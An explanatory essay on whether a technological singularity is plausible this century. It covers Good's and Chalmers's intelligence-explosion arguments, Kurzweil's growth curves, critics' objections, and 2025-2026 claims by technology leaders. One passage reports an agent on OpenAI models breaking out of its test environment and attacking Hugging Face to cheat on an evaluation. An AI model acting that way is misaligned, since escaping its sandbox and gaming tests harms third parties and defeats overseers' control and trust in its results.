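# Is a technological singularity plausible in the 21st century, and do its forecasters assume that everything will go right?

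## What is a technological singularity, and what would count as one this century?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which superhuman machine intelligence makes change so fast that earlier ways of predicting human affairs stop working. The idea centres on a superintelligence, a machine that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Many accounts add an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which machines design better machines, with each generation arriving faster or improving by more than the last. Critics reply that this cannot happen, or that people who forecast it assume "everything that can go right will go right". In 2026, the heads of several technology companies announced that the singularity had already begun.

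The dispute mixes three questions that need separate answers: whether a singularity can happen at all, whether it will happen by a stated date, and whether it will turn out well. The word has also changed meaning several times since the 1950s, which adds to the confusion.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled discussing with John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, how the accelerating progress of technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. As Ulam reported it, the remark was about technology in general and did not mention thinking machines. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced those in 1965, when he argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing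 machines. Good used the term "intelligence explosion" rather than "singularity".

In a 1983 article for the magazine *Omni*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge compared the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. His 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity", which spread widely online, listed four routes to such intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge thought any of these would bring humanity to "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

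The comparison with black holes explains the term "singularity" better than its mathematical meaning does. In mathematics, a singularity is typically a point where a quantity grows without limit or has no defined value. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report on some years of organised debate between supporters and critics, instead traces the modern usage to the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole past which an outside observer sees nothing. On this reading, a technological singularity requires only that people living before it cannot foresee what happens after it, even if no quantity becomes infinite.

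Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the idea to its largest audience with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. He defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he used long-run growth curves to date it to 2045. He also expected humans to outgrow their biological bodies and brains and merge with the machines, which Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, describes as his twist on Vinge. Eden treats enhanced humans and superhuman software as separate scenarios, the first usually presented as a promise and the second often as a threat, and blames much of the confusion in the debate on writers who swap one for the other. The claim that computers will surpass human intelligence this century concerns the software scenario.

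### Three meanings in one word

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and for years one of the idea's best-known advocates, sorted uses of the term into three schools. The accelerating change school, represented mainly by Kurzweil, holds that technology speeds up its own development, so the next few decades will bring more change than the last few did. In its strong version, the curves are smooth enough to date future inventions. The event horizon school, which follows Vinge, holds that the future becomes strange once minds smarter than ours shape it. In its strong version, the future becomes wholly unpredictable, because knowing what a superior mind will do would require being as clever as it is. The intelligence explosion school, which follows Good, holds that once intelligence can improve intelligence, each improvement helps produce the next. In its strong version, this process runs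 away like a nuclear chain reaction.

The three ideas are compatible in their modest forms, but their strong forms conflict. Yudkowsky complained that people moved between the strong forms without noticing this. Kurzweil, for example, extends a smooth curve past the arrival of superhuman machines, but if that arrival is a horizon we can't see past, no one can predict what follows. A smooth curve also rules out a sudden upswing.

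Eden is more conciliatory and finds three elements common to every careful account, namely superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. These elements help identify what a critic denies. Eden's example is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration, and superintelligence as a next step in evolution, but sees no discontinuity. Chaisson argues that, on a cosmic scale, this step need not matter more than earlier arrivals of complex systems.

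### A ladder of three claims

For judging forecasts, a ladder of claims serves better than a definition. The claims rise in strength:

1. **Existence.** People build superhuman computers.
2. **Runaway.** Those computers improve themselves, or design successors, in a loop that gathers speed.
3. **Transformation.** The result remakes the world within years, not over generations.

Each claim needs its own evidence. The existence claim would require machines that outperform leading specialists in nearly all intellectual work, so even spectacular success in one field would not be enough. Kahn reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 machine-generated papers on more than 370 open mathematical problems, which left many mathematicians shaken. The papers are strong evidence about what machines can do in mathematics, but weaker evidence about other work, such as running a company.

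A runaway requires more than recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems that then do the same. This process can continue without becoming a runaway. If each generation adds half as much capability as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first generation's gain, however many generations follow. To count as transformation, the effects also have to appear quickly outside the laboratory, in economic growth, scientific output or the way states and firms work.

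Someone can therefore accept a weaker claim and reject a stronger one. Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot who later turned to brain research, granted in 2008 that computers might improve themselves, but thought this would only bring them a little sooner to the limits on how big and fast a computer can be. Another sceptic could accept runaway self-improvement and still expect factories, clinical trials and legislatures to hold its consequences to a human pace.

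The rungs of this ladder do not strictly follow from one another, though. AI systems could begin to speed up AI research while they are still worse than people at much else, so a feedback loop might start before anyone has built a superhuman computer. Millions of copies of a merely competent machine might also transform an economy without an intelligence explosion. None of the rungs includes consciousness. Vinge and Kurzweil both expected machines to become self-aware, but a machine could design its successor and put its own designers out of work whether or not it is conscious.

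### Possible, plausible, probable, certain

People can make the same claim about the singularity with different degrees of confidence. An event is possible if no law of logic or physics rules it out. It is plausible if someone can also describe a route to it from present conditions and no known obstacle clearly blocks that route. It is probable if the odds are better than even, and certain only if no reasonable doubt remains. People arguing about the singularity often confuse these levels. For example, a defender may conclude that superhuman computers are coming because nothing in physics forbids them, and a critic may conclude that they are fantasy because their arrival is not certain.

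The deadline also matters. Anything that happens by 2030 also happens by 2100, so the later deadline is at least as likely to be met, and from December 2026 it allows 74 years rather than four. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of superhuman computers by the end of 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2100. If 2030 passes without them, the first 10 points are ruled out, and the chance for the rest of the century becomes 40 in 90, or about 44 per cent, which is only six points lower. The estimate would fall much further for someone who had put nearly all the odds on the 2020s, because that person's reasons for expecting the event at all would be in doubt. Doubts about a singularity by 2030 are therefore only weak evidence against one this century, and a good case for one this century does little to support the earlier date.

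### The Singularitarians

Mark Potts, a member of the Extropians, a techno-optimist circle of the 1990s, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believes in the concept of a technological singularity. The usual meaning has since narrowed to someone who expects a singularity, thinks it can be good, and often works to bring it about or steer it. Kurzweil defines the term more loosely, as someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her life.

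The movement took shape in 2000, when Yudkowsky published *The Singularitarian Principles*, which described the singularity as a possible and beneficial secular event that adherents work towards. That year he also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An annual Singularity Summit ran from 2006 to 2012, and in 2009 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announced Singularity University. The science journalist John Horgan called the idea a religious vision rather than a scientific one, and borrowed the novelist Ken MacLeod's joke about a rapture for nerds. Kurzweil answered that his forecasts rest on decades of data about computing. Horgan's charge is about why people find the belief attractive and doesn't settle whether it is true.

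Singularitarians don't have to believe that a singularity will turn out well. Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed it up. Within eight months of founding the institute, he had begun to worry that high intelligence would not make an AI benevolent, and he turned from building powerful AI to making it friendly. He still expected an intelligence explosion, but he feared it. Critics who say Singularitarians assume everything will go right need to specify whether "right" means that the technology arrives or that people are glad when it does.

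### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

Until June 2025, all sides treated the singularity as a future event. That month Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. He also wrote that people were close to building superintelligence but had not yet done so. He called the use of AI tools in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. He expected gradual change along one smooth curve, with people in the 2030s still loving their families and swimming in lakes. Although Altman uses the term "event horizon", his view is what Yudkowsky calls accelerating change, because he forecasts what lies beyond the horizon, including robots doing real-world tasks in 2027.

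Altman went further in July 2026, saying on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He still described a single exponential with no decisive tipping point, so he was giving his 2025 picture a new label and not claiming that superintelligence had arrived.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI developer xAI, had already declared in January 2026 that "we have entered the Singularity", according to Electrek (2026). He had earlier predicted human-level AI for 2025 and then for 2026. On a podcast that month, he explained the term as a point of no return, similar to an event horizon, according to LaPresse (2026). But at the World Economic Forum in Davos, also in January, he said that AI smarter than any human might come by the end of the year and would come no later than 2027, as reported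 in The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026). The two statements are consistent only if "entering" the singularity means passing the point where superhuman computers become unavoidable, some time before they exist. In the summer, Musk explained his claim by saying that AI is "already superhuman at many things", as quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). That falls short of the existence claim, which requires AI to be superhuman at nearly all things.

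Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 by saying that humanity was at "the foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that his team had debated the line beforehand. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that a month later he said people would realise in ten years that they had been standing in those foothills. He also thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas, could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. This is the full transformation claim, and Hassabis places the transformation in the future.

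The founders of the payments company Stripe, Patrick and John Collison, used the word for something much more modest. In a letter to investors on 19 August, Stripe (2026) dated the beginning of the singularity to 1 January, but called the word "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked" and distanced itself from millenarian forecasts. The company had seen a large change in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start firms, and had decided to act on it. Kahn reports that incorporations through Stripe's own service more than doubled, and new sign-ups rose by 50 per cent in a year. These increases could have arisen without a superhuman computer. They may be early signs of transformation, or they may equally reflect a burst of one-person businesses, which have grown by a fifth since 2025 while the founding of larger firms stayed roughly flat.

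In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, held before an audience in April, Patrick Collison told the two investors, who had gone to work at Meta, that it was day 120 of the singularity. Friedman agreed that it had begun but called this "the slow part", because people at the AI laboratories still make the decisions, hold the meetings and need to sleep. He said progress would speed up once the systems improved themselves. Gross said that nobody really knows what a singularity is, and that the nearest precedent he could think of was China's entry into the World Trade Organization.

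The most considered declaration that the singularity has arrived came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, defines the singularity as AI speeding up scientific and technical progress so much that humans struggle to keep up, quotes Vinge in support, and concludes, "The singularity is here." His evidence is that AI systems had that year contributed core insights to long-standing mathematical problems, designed viruses and drug candidates, and begun to operate laboratory equipment. In the introduction to the published text, he refers to the "early stages". Clark is claiming that transformation has started, through science. He does not say that AI has entered a runaway loop of self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive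 AI improvement could outpace the humans*, in May he had put the odds that an AI system could train a more powerful successor with no human involved at roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028 and 30 per cent by 2027.

No speaker claimed in these statements that a machine already surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. All the speakers also have a commercial interest in excitement about AI, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus stresses. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he describes outlandish claims as practically part of a chief executive's job and complains that Altman never defines "singularity".

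Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, for whom a singularity would require an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. Jackson applied this standard to an agent running on two OpenAI models, which had broken out of its test environment that July and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. The agent fell short because it was pursuing a task that people had given it, and OpenAI could still shut it down. Jackson's standard measures independence from human control, which the ladder leaves out. Machines could reach all three rungs while still obeying people, or disobey them without having reached the first.

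## Why would superhuman computers lead to an intelligence explosion?

In only a few lines, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) makes the best-known argument that superhuman computers would improve themselves in a runaway loop.

### The argument of 1965

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. With the steps he skipped written in, his argument runs:

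1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine can design one better than itself.
5. Its successor is a better designer still and can do the same, and so on down the line.
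6. So machine intelligence explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Steps 4 and 5 are missing from the original. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the original only implies that the process repeats, although without repetition there would be one improvement and no explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and hardware, as long as each round of improvements adds to the capacity for the next. The loop therefore does not require a single program that rewrites its own code.

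In a 1959 IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good predicted an "explosion" once machines could design better machines, and left open whether it would bring utopia or extermination. In 1965 he added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often end the quotation just before this condition, which affects whether the explosion would turn out well but not whether it would happen.

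Good also answered two objections. The first came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. He gave no evidence for this figure, and if the step beyond human level cost a thousand times as much, the loop might never start.

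He called the explosion unquestionable, but his argument leaves several things out. It compares the machine with any one person, but thousands of people work together to design computers. A machine could outclass every individual engineer and still do worse than the whole industry, unless it ran in many copies. He also doesn't say how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. The improvements could shrink from one generation to the next, and if every new design took twenty years, nobody would call the result an explosion. Someone would also have to make the chips for each design, supply the power and pay for both.

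A less obvious assumption is that the loop can tell an improvement from a mere change. According to *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), Good's argument works only if whatever recognises improvements stays reliable while the system that proposes them changes. A language model that learns to imitate its own output exactly does not change, and one that learns from a limited sample of that output may drift or lose variety. To get better, it needs an outside criterion. This is a small problem when the aim is to make a program run faster, since run time can be measured, but a larger one when the system has to judge which research question is worth a year's work.

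### A version with explicit premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

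1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the three periods, which Chalmers also treats as within centuries, perhaps allowing an extra century. Even if every premise is true, superintelligence need not arrive this century. For example, human-level AI could arrive in 2080 and superintelligence in 2120, after two steps of twenty years each. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) concluded that AI++ is not coming in the lifetime of anyone now alive, but that goes too far, because "within centuries" also allows an earlier date. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one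 half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades (by 2040).

Chalmers gives two arguments for the premise that AI will exist. The first is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), where he answers 26 commentaries, Chalmers now gives the evolutionary argument only a supporting role. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had objected that intelligence may evolve only by extraordinary luck. Any beings able to consider the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was, so their own existence is poor evidence that it evolves easily.

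The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation is not clearly extendible either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Learning algorithms and ordinary programs do seem extendible, and Chalmers expects one of these to produce AI or soon follow it.

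The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on Good's reasoning, which depends on the proportionality thesis. This thesis states that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, and superintelligence means a hundredfold increase, reaching it takes 49 generations. That is about half a century at one generation a year, or about four years at one a month, so the thesis alone does not determine the speed. If the gains instead halve each time, intelligence levels off at about 21 per cent above the starting point.

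To defend the thesis, Chalmers observes that the gap in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. This is thin support because it is a single case, it leaves out the colleagues and earlier results that Turing drew on, and it lies within the range of human ability, while the thesis has to hold well above that range. Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on the thesis, and conceded that the prospects for a full-blown singularity may depend largely on it.

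A teacher in one of his audiences in Berkeley gave an example in which the thesis fails. A superteacher is a teacher whom we have taught to surpass all existing teachers. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone believes this. A teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone doesn't make an intelligence explosion likely. Defenders have to show that designing AI differs from teaching, for instance because designers can replace a machine's "brain" but teachers can't replace a pupil's.

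Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that they have not done so. He considers it an extraordinary claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines surpass humans as far as humans surpass mice, and says its defenders need to give many excellent reasons for it, especially as good ideas tend to become harder to find. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats the argument as proof, but it is weaker against Chalmers, who claimed only a prima facie case. AI researchers are split. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them about a related argument, that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave a 41 to 60 per cent chance that this is broadly correct, the same range as in 2016.

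### Defeaters and other obstacles

In the published argument, Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones. A nuclear war would qualify, because engineers could not use their knowledge without laboratories. A natural ceiling on intelligence would not, because the capacity would never have existed and one of the premises would be false. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, interpreted "absent defeaters" more broadly on the site of the IEET, a technology think tank. He took it to mean absent anything that might get in the way, which would reduce the argument to little more than the claim that superintelligence will come unless something stops it.

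Chalmers discusses both sorts of obstacle:

| Obstacle | How it would prevent an explosion | Chalmers's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the space of possible minds | Human intelligence is already near the maximum | It would be surprising if evolution had just reached a ceiling |
| Failure of takeoff | Higher intelligence is possible, but humans can't build it | Unlikely, given the case for AI and AI+ |
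| Diminishing returns | Each gain is smaller than the last | Perhaps the most serious threat to the premises |
| Weak correlation | Machines improve at programming, say, but not at science or diplomacy | An open question, though enough abilities will probably rise together |
| Disaster or shortage | War, accident or lack of resources halts the work | Nobody can rule out disasters; energy should last for many generations of AI+ |
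| Disinclination | People, or AI+ systems, choose not to build successors | Among the most likely defeaters |
| Active prevention | Governments or AI+ systems block the work | Also among the most likely, but perhaps impossible to keep up for ever |

The conclusion holds only if no row of the table applies. The first four would make a premise false, and the last three are defeaters that Chalmers explicitly sets aside. He acknowledges that setbacks are possible but gives no figure for how likely they are, so we can't derive a probability that superintelligence will arrive from his argument.

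He considers a lack of will the most likely defeater. When he raised the possibility of a government ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to stop AI+, because a ban would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. A single AI+ that strongly favoured building greater AI+ might also overcome everyone else's reluctance, but only if it came first, since any existing AI+ systems might be able to keep it in check.

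### Faster thinking and better thinking

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a speed explosion, an idea closely related to the intelligence explosion. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The periods add up to four years, by the end of which computing speed would be infinite.

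Growth cannot physically reach infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this would happen only if the generation time, meaning the time for one cycle of the feedback loop, shrank rapidly towards zero. He thinks this is highly unlikely because factories need time to make chips and developers need time to train models. However, a runaway does not require infinite growth, and the loop could still accelerate for a long while before the generation time reached its minimum.

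Chalmers regards speed and intelligence as independent, so either could explode without the other. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012) asked who would notice a speed explosion. He imagined a society of intelligent programs in a virtual world that runs on ever faster computers. If the hardware speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, they notice no change within their own world but see the outside world slow down. If the acceleration is steep enough, their endless future fits into a finite amount of outside time.

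People outside the virtual world can't witness an intelligence explosion either. For a while they could record events inside it and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. An advanced society would also have good reasons to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise. If the virtual world was confined to a fixed amount of matter, outsiders would see something like an odd physical process. If it spread by turning more and more matter into computers, they would have to flee or die before they could see much of it. Hutter concludes that a speed explosion is inevitable in this scenario, but an intelligence explosion may not happen, or may happen without anyone being able to recognise it.

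Chalmers replied that real acceleration would be uneven, so insiders would have slower processes to compare themselves with, and that better algorithms would change what they could do as well as how fast they did it. He also doubted that the difference between thinking faster and thinking better matters much at the extreme. A being that achieved in one second what the hundreds of scientists on the Manhattan Project achieved in years would be far beyond us even if it only thought faster. On whether a singularity is plausible, Chalmers has the stronger argument. Hutter's puzzle arises only in a virtual world that exchanges little with the outside, and people who could not follow a machine's reasoning could still notice new medicines, weapons or factories.

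Hutter's point about information does matter in practice, though. If the thinker speeds up but the world does not, the thinker has more time to reflect on each observation but gets no more observations. Its decisions improve up to a point, and then it needs more data to improve them further. For example, a program that does a year's thinking in a minute still has to wait for a drug trial to finish.

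Hutter also asked whether intelligence has a maximum. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, some strategies are perfect, and no amount of computing could beat them. He and Shane Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scored it between zero and one. The top score belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run, so real machines could approach that score but never reach it. This limit makes an explosion look impossible partly because of the choice of scale. As a machine's score *I* approaches 1, the quantity 1/(1 − *I*) grows towards infinity, although the machine is the same. A tiny difference in score might also decide a contest between two near-perfect agents.

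Chalmers avoids the measurement problem by leaving general intelligence out of his argument. He needs only one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a second that people care about and that improves with the first, such as scientific reasoning. Both are easier to test than general intelligence.

### Six objections and six replies

The most systematic case against an intelligence explosion is *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, by the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016). Walsh thought superhuman machines were 30 or 40 years away, but gave six arguments that their intelligence would not then grow exponentially. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) answered all six in *The Singularity May Be Near*, although in 2015 he had made arguments similar to Walsh's.

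Walsh's best-known argument is that speed does not create intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replied that nobody has given a dog thousands of years of training, and that an Intel 286, a 1980s processor, is too slow to recognise live speech but would manage it if it ran faster. The processor would also need the right program, however, which is exactly what Walsh says speed cannot supply. Walsh is right about speed in general, but this does little to weaken Good's case, because the machine in Good's argument is already a better designer than any human. It is more like a brilliant engineer who thinks faster than like a dog who does. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cites Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a human and so do over a thousand years of mental work in a day.

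Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be a tipping point. It is one stretch of a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and it isn't clear whether the machine has to beat the average person or the cleverest. Yampolskiy appealed to the Church–Turing thesis, according to which a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what an idealised general-purpose computer can. This reply fails because an ordinary laptop with enough memory is just as universal, and laptops have not caused an intelligence explosion. A better answer is that human level matters only because humans currently design the machines. Chalmers allows that the loop could start with a machine well below human level overall, if it was good enough at improving itself, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the threshold in one formal capacity, self-reference. Walsh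 accepts that there may be a tipping point somewhere. His objection is a good reason to drop the term "human-level", but the argument still works with "good enough at AI research" in its place.

Walsh notes that physical laws limit the intelligence of any machine, and that complex systems may have limits of their own, much as primates with brains of a given size tend to live in groups of a given size. He sees no reason why these limits must be far above human intelligence. Yampolskiy answers that they may be too distant to matter, and adds that physical constants might change faster than machines improve, which is too speculative to help. The dispute is about how far the limits are above us. Machines already play chess and Go far better than any human, so human play was well below the limit in those games. Nobody knows whether the same is true of intellectual work as a whole, but Yampolskiy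 has the stronger argument, because it would be an odd coincidence if the first species able to build computers were also about as intelligent as anything can be.

Another objection to an intelligence explosion comes from computational complexity. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case of them, and others grow so fast in difficulty that even exponentially improving computers fall behind. Walsh infers that machines will run into problems they cannot solve well. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence does not have to solve impossible problems, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. His hope that new kinds of computer would remove the barriers is less convincing, because quantum computers cannot decide undecidable problems either. Complexity would stop the loop only if designing better AI were itself an intractable problem,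 and Walsh gives no argument that it is.

Diminishing returns are a more serious problem. Walsh's example is again a machine whose gains halve each time. Yampolskiy countered with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose terms keep shrinking while the total grows without limit. He is right, but the total needs 12,367 terms to pass 10. A machine with gains like these would need more than 12,000 generations to add ten times its first improvement, which is hardly an explosion unless the generations become extremely short. The series shows only that shrinking gains need not stop a runaway, and how quickly gains shrink in AI research has to be measured.

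Walsh and Yampolskiy both rate one remaining objection highly. Walsh distinguishes the intelligence to do a task from the ability to get better at it. He wrote in 2016 that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had greatly improved speech recognition, but that people still had to improve deep learning itself, and had done so slowly. Humans also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to get better at learning. Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at everything, including AI research. But he admitted that its power to improve intelligence further was speculation, and he called Walsh's objection probably the strongest of the six.

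His definition implies that a superintelligence would be good at AI research, but not that the research would keep producing gains or that machines with narrower talents would become good at it. Walsh's example is out of date. As Ord recounts, AI systems have since helped to find more efficient ways of multiplying matrices, the basic operation of neural networks, and to write the code for new AI systems. Such help leads to an intelligence explosion only if the improved systems are enough better at AI research to keep the gains coming.

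## Can the date be read off past growth curves?

Good and Chalmers based their arguments on machines that design better machines, and neither derived a date. Kurzweil gets his date by measuring how fast technology improved in the past and extending the curve to the year in which computers become powerful enough to transform human life. He also expects machines to improve their own designs, but he does not use this to calculate the date.

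### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls his pattern the law of accelerating returns. He argues that any evolutionary process, biological or technological, uses the products of one stage to build the next, so its power grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he wrote that the power and price-performance of information technology were doubling roughly every year. He also expects the growth rate itself to rise, because better chips bring in more revenue and the industry spends part of it on research.

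The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Moore put the interval at one year in 1965 and at two years in 1975. *Where will technology lead us?* (Kurzweil, 2002) treats Moore's law as part of a longer trend. It describes a plot of 49 computing devices from the previous century that showed exponential growth across five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a limit. As a technology approaches its limit, engineers look harder for a replacement, and the next S-curve starts from a higher level. Together, the S-curves form an exponential curve. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to be the sixth technology.

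### From one brain to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil needs to know how much computing a brain does before he can predict machine intelligence from the trend toward cheaper computing. He starts with a small piece of nervous tissue whose function engineers can reproduce, and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that one layer of the retina detects edges and movements ten million times a second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The brain weighs some 75,000 times as much as that tissue, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Similar estimates from hearing and the cerebellum gave 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Kurzweil chose 10¹⁶ calculations per second to be cautious, and thought that copying a particular person's memories and personality might take 10¹⁹.

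This scaling assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as much per gram, or per neuron, as the sampled parts. Kurzweil responds that errors hardly matter when growth is exponential. He estimates that if the brain needs a thousand times more computing than he thinks, the singularity would come only about eight years later.

He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020, and the software to take about a decade longer. The software would come from reverse-engineering the brain by scanning its regions in ever finer detail and turning the data into working models. By 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell the machine from a person. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a stronger claim he has made for 2029, that an AI will be able to do everything any human can do.

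The later date rests on a separate calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs from his 2005 book. In outline:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, so it adds 10²⁶ calculations per second each year.
3. Ten billion human brains, at 10¹⁶ each, also make 10²⁶.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶, so one year's new hardware has a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
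5. Such an expansion is a profound and disruptive transformation, so the singularity comes in 2045.

AI Impacts finds the last step arbitrary. If the new hardware built each year in the early 2030s matches all of humanity, it is unclear why the disruption should come only when that figure is a billion times larger.

The fourth step is also demanding. Getting from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes 30 doublings. Kurzweil allows about 14 years for them, or less than six months each, although he reports that recent doublings have taken roughly a year. He can defend this only by assuming that growth speeds up considerably. At one doubling a year, the 30 doublings would end around 2061, and at one every two years, around 2091. Anyone who accepts the rest of his reasoning therefore has a much stronger case for a singularity this century than for one in 2045.

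### Exponentials, S-curves and the missing knee

The physicist Theodore Modis compiled one of the sets of historical milestones that Kurzweil used in his charts, but rejects his conclusion. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth always turns out to follow an S-curve. The simplest S-curve is the logistic, in which the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply slowly when there are few rabbits, and slowly again when there is little grass left. The formula is

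X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. Modis's example has a ceiling of 100, a midpoint at year 50 and a steepness of 0.1. In its early years this curve almost coincides with the exponential 100e^(0.1(t − 50)), which doubles about every seven years:

| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 4.98 | 4.74 |
| 30 | 13.5 | 11.9 |
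| 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 80 | 2,009 | 95 |
| 100 | 14,841 | 99 |

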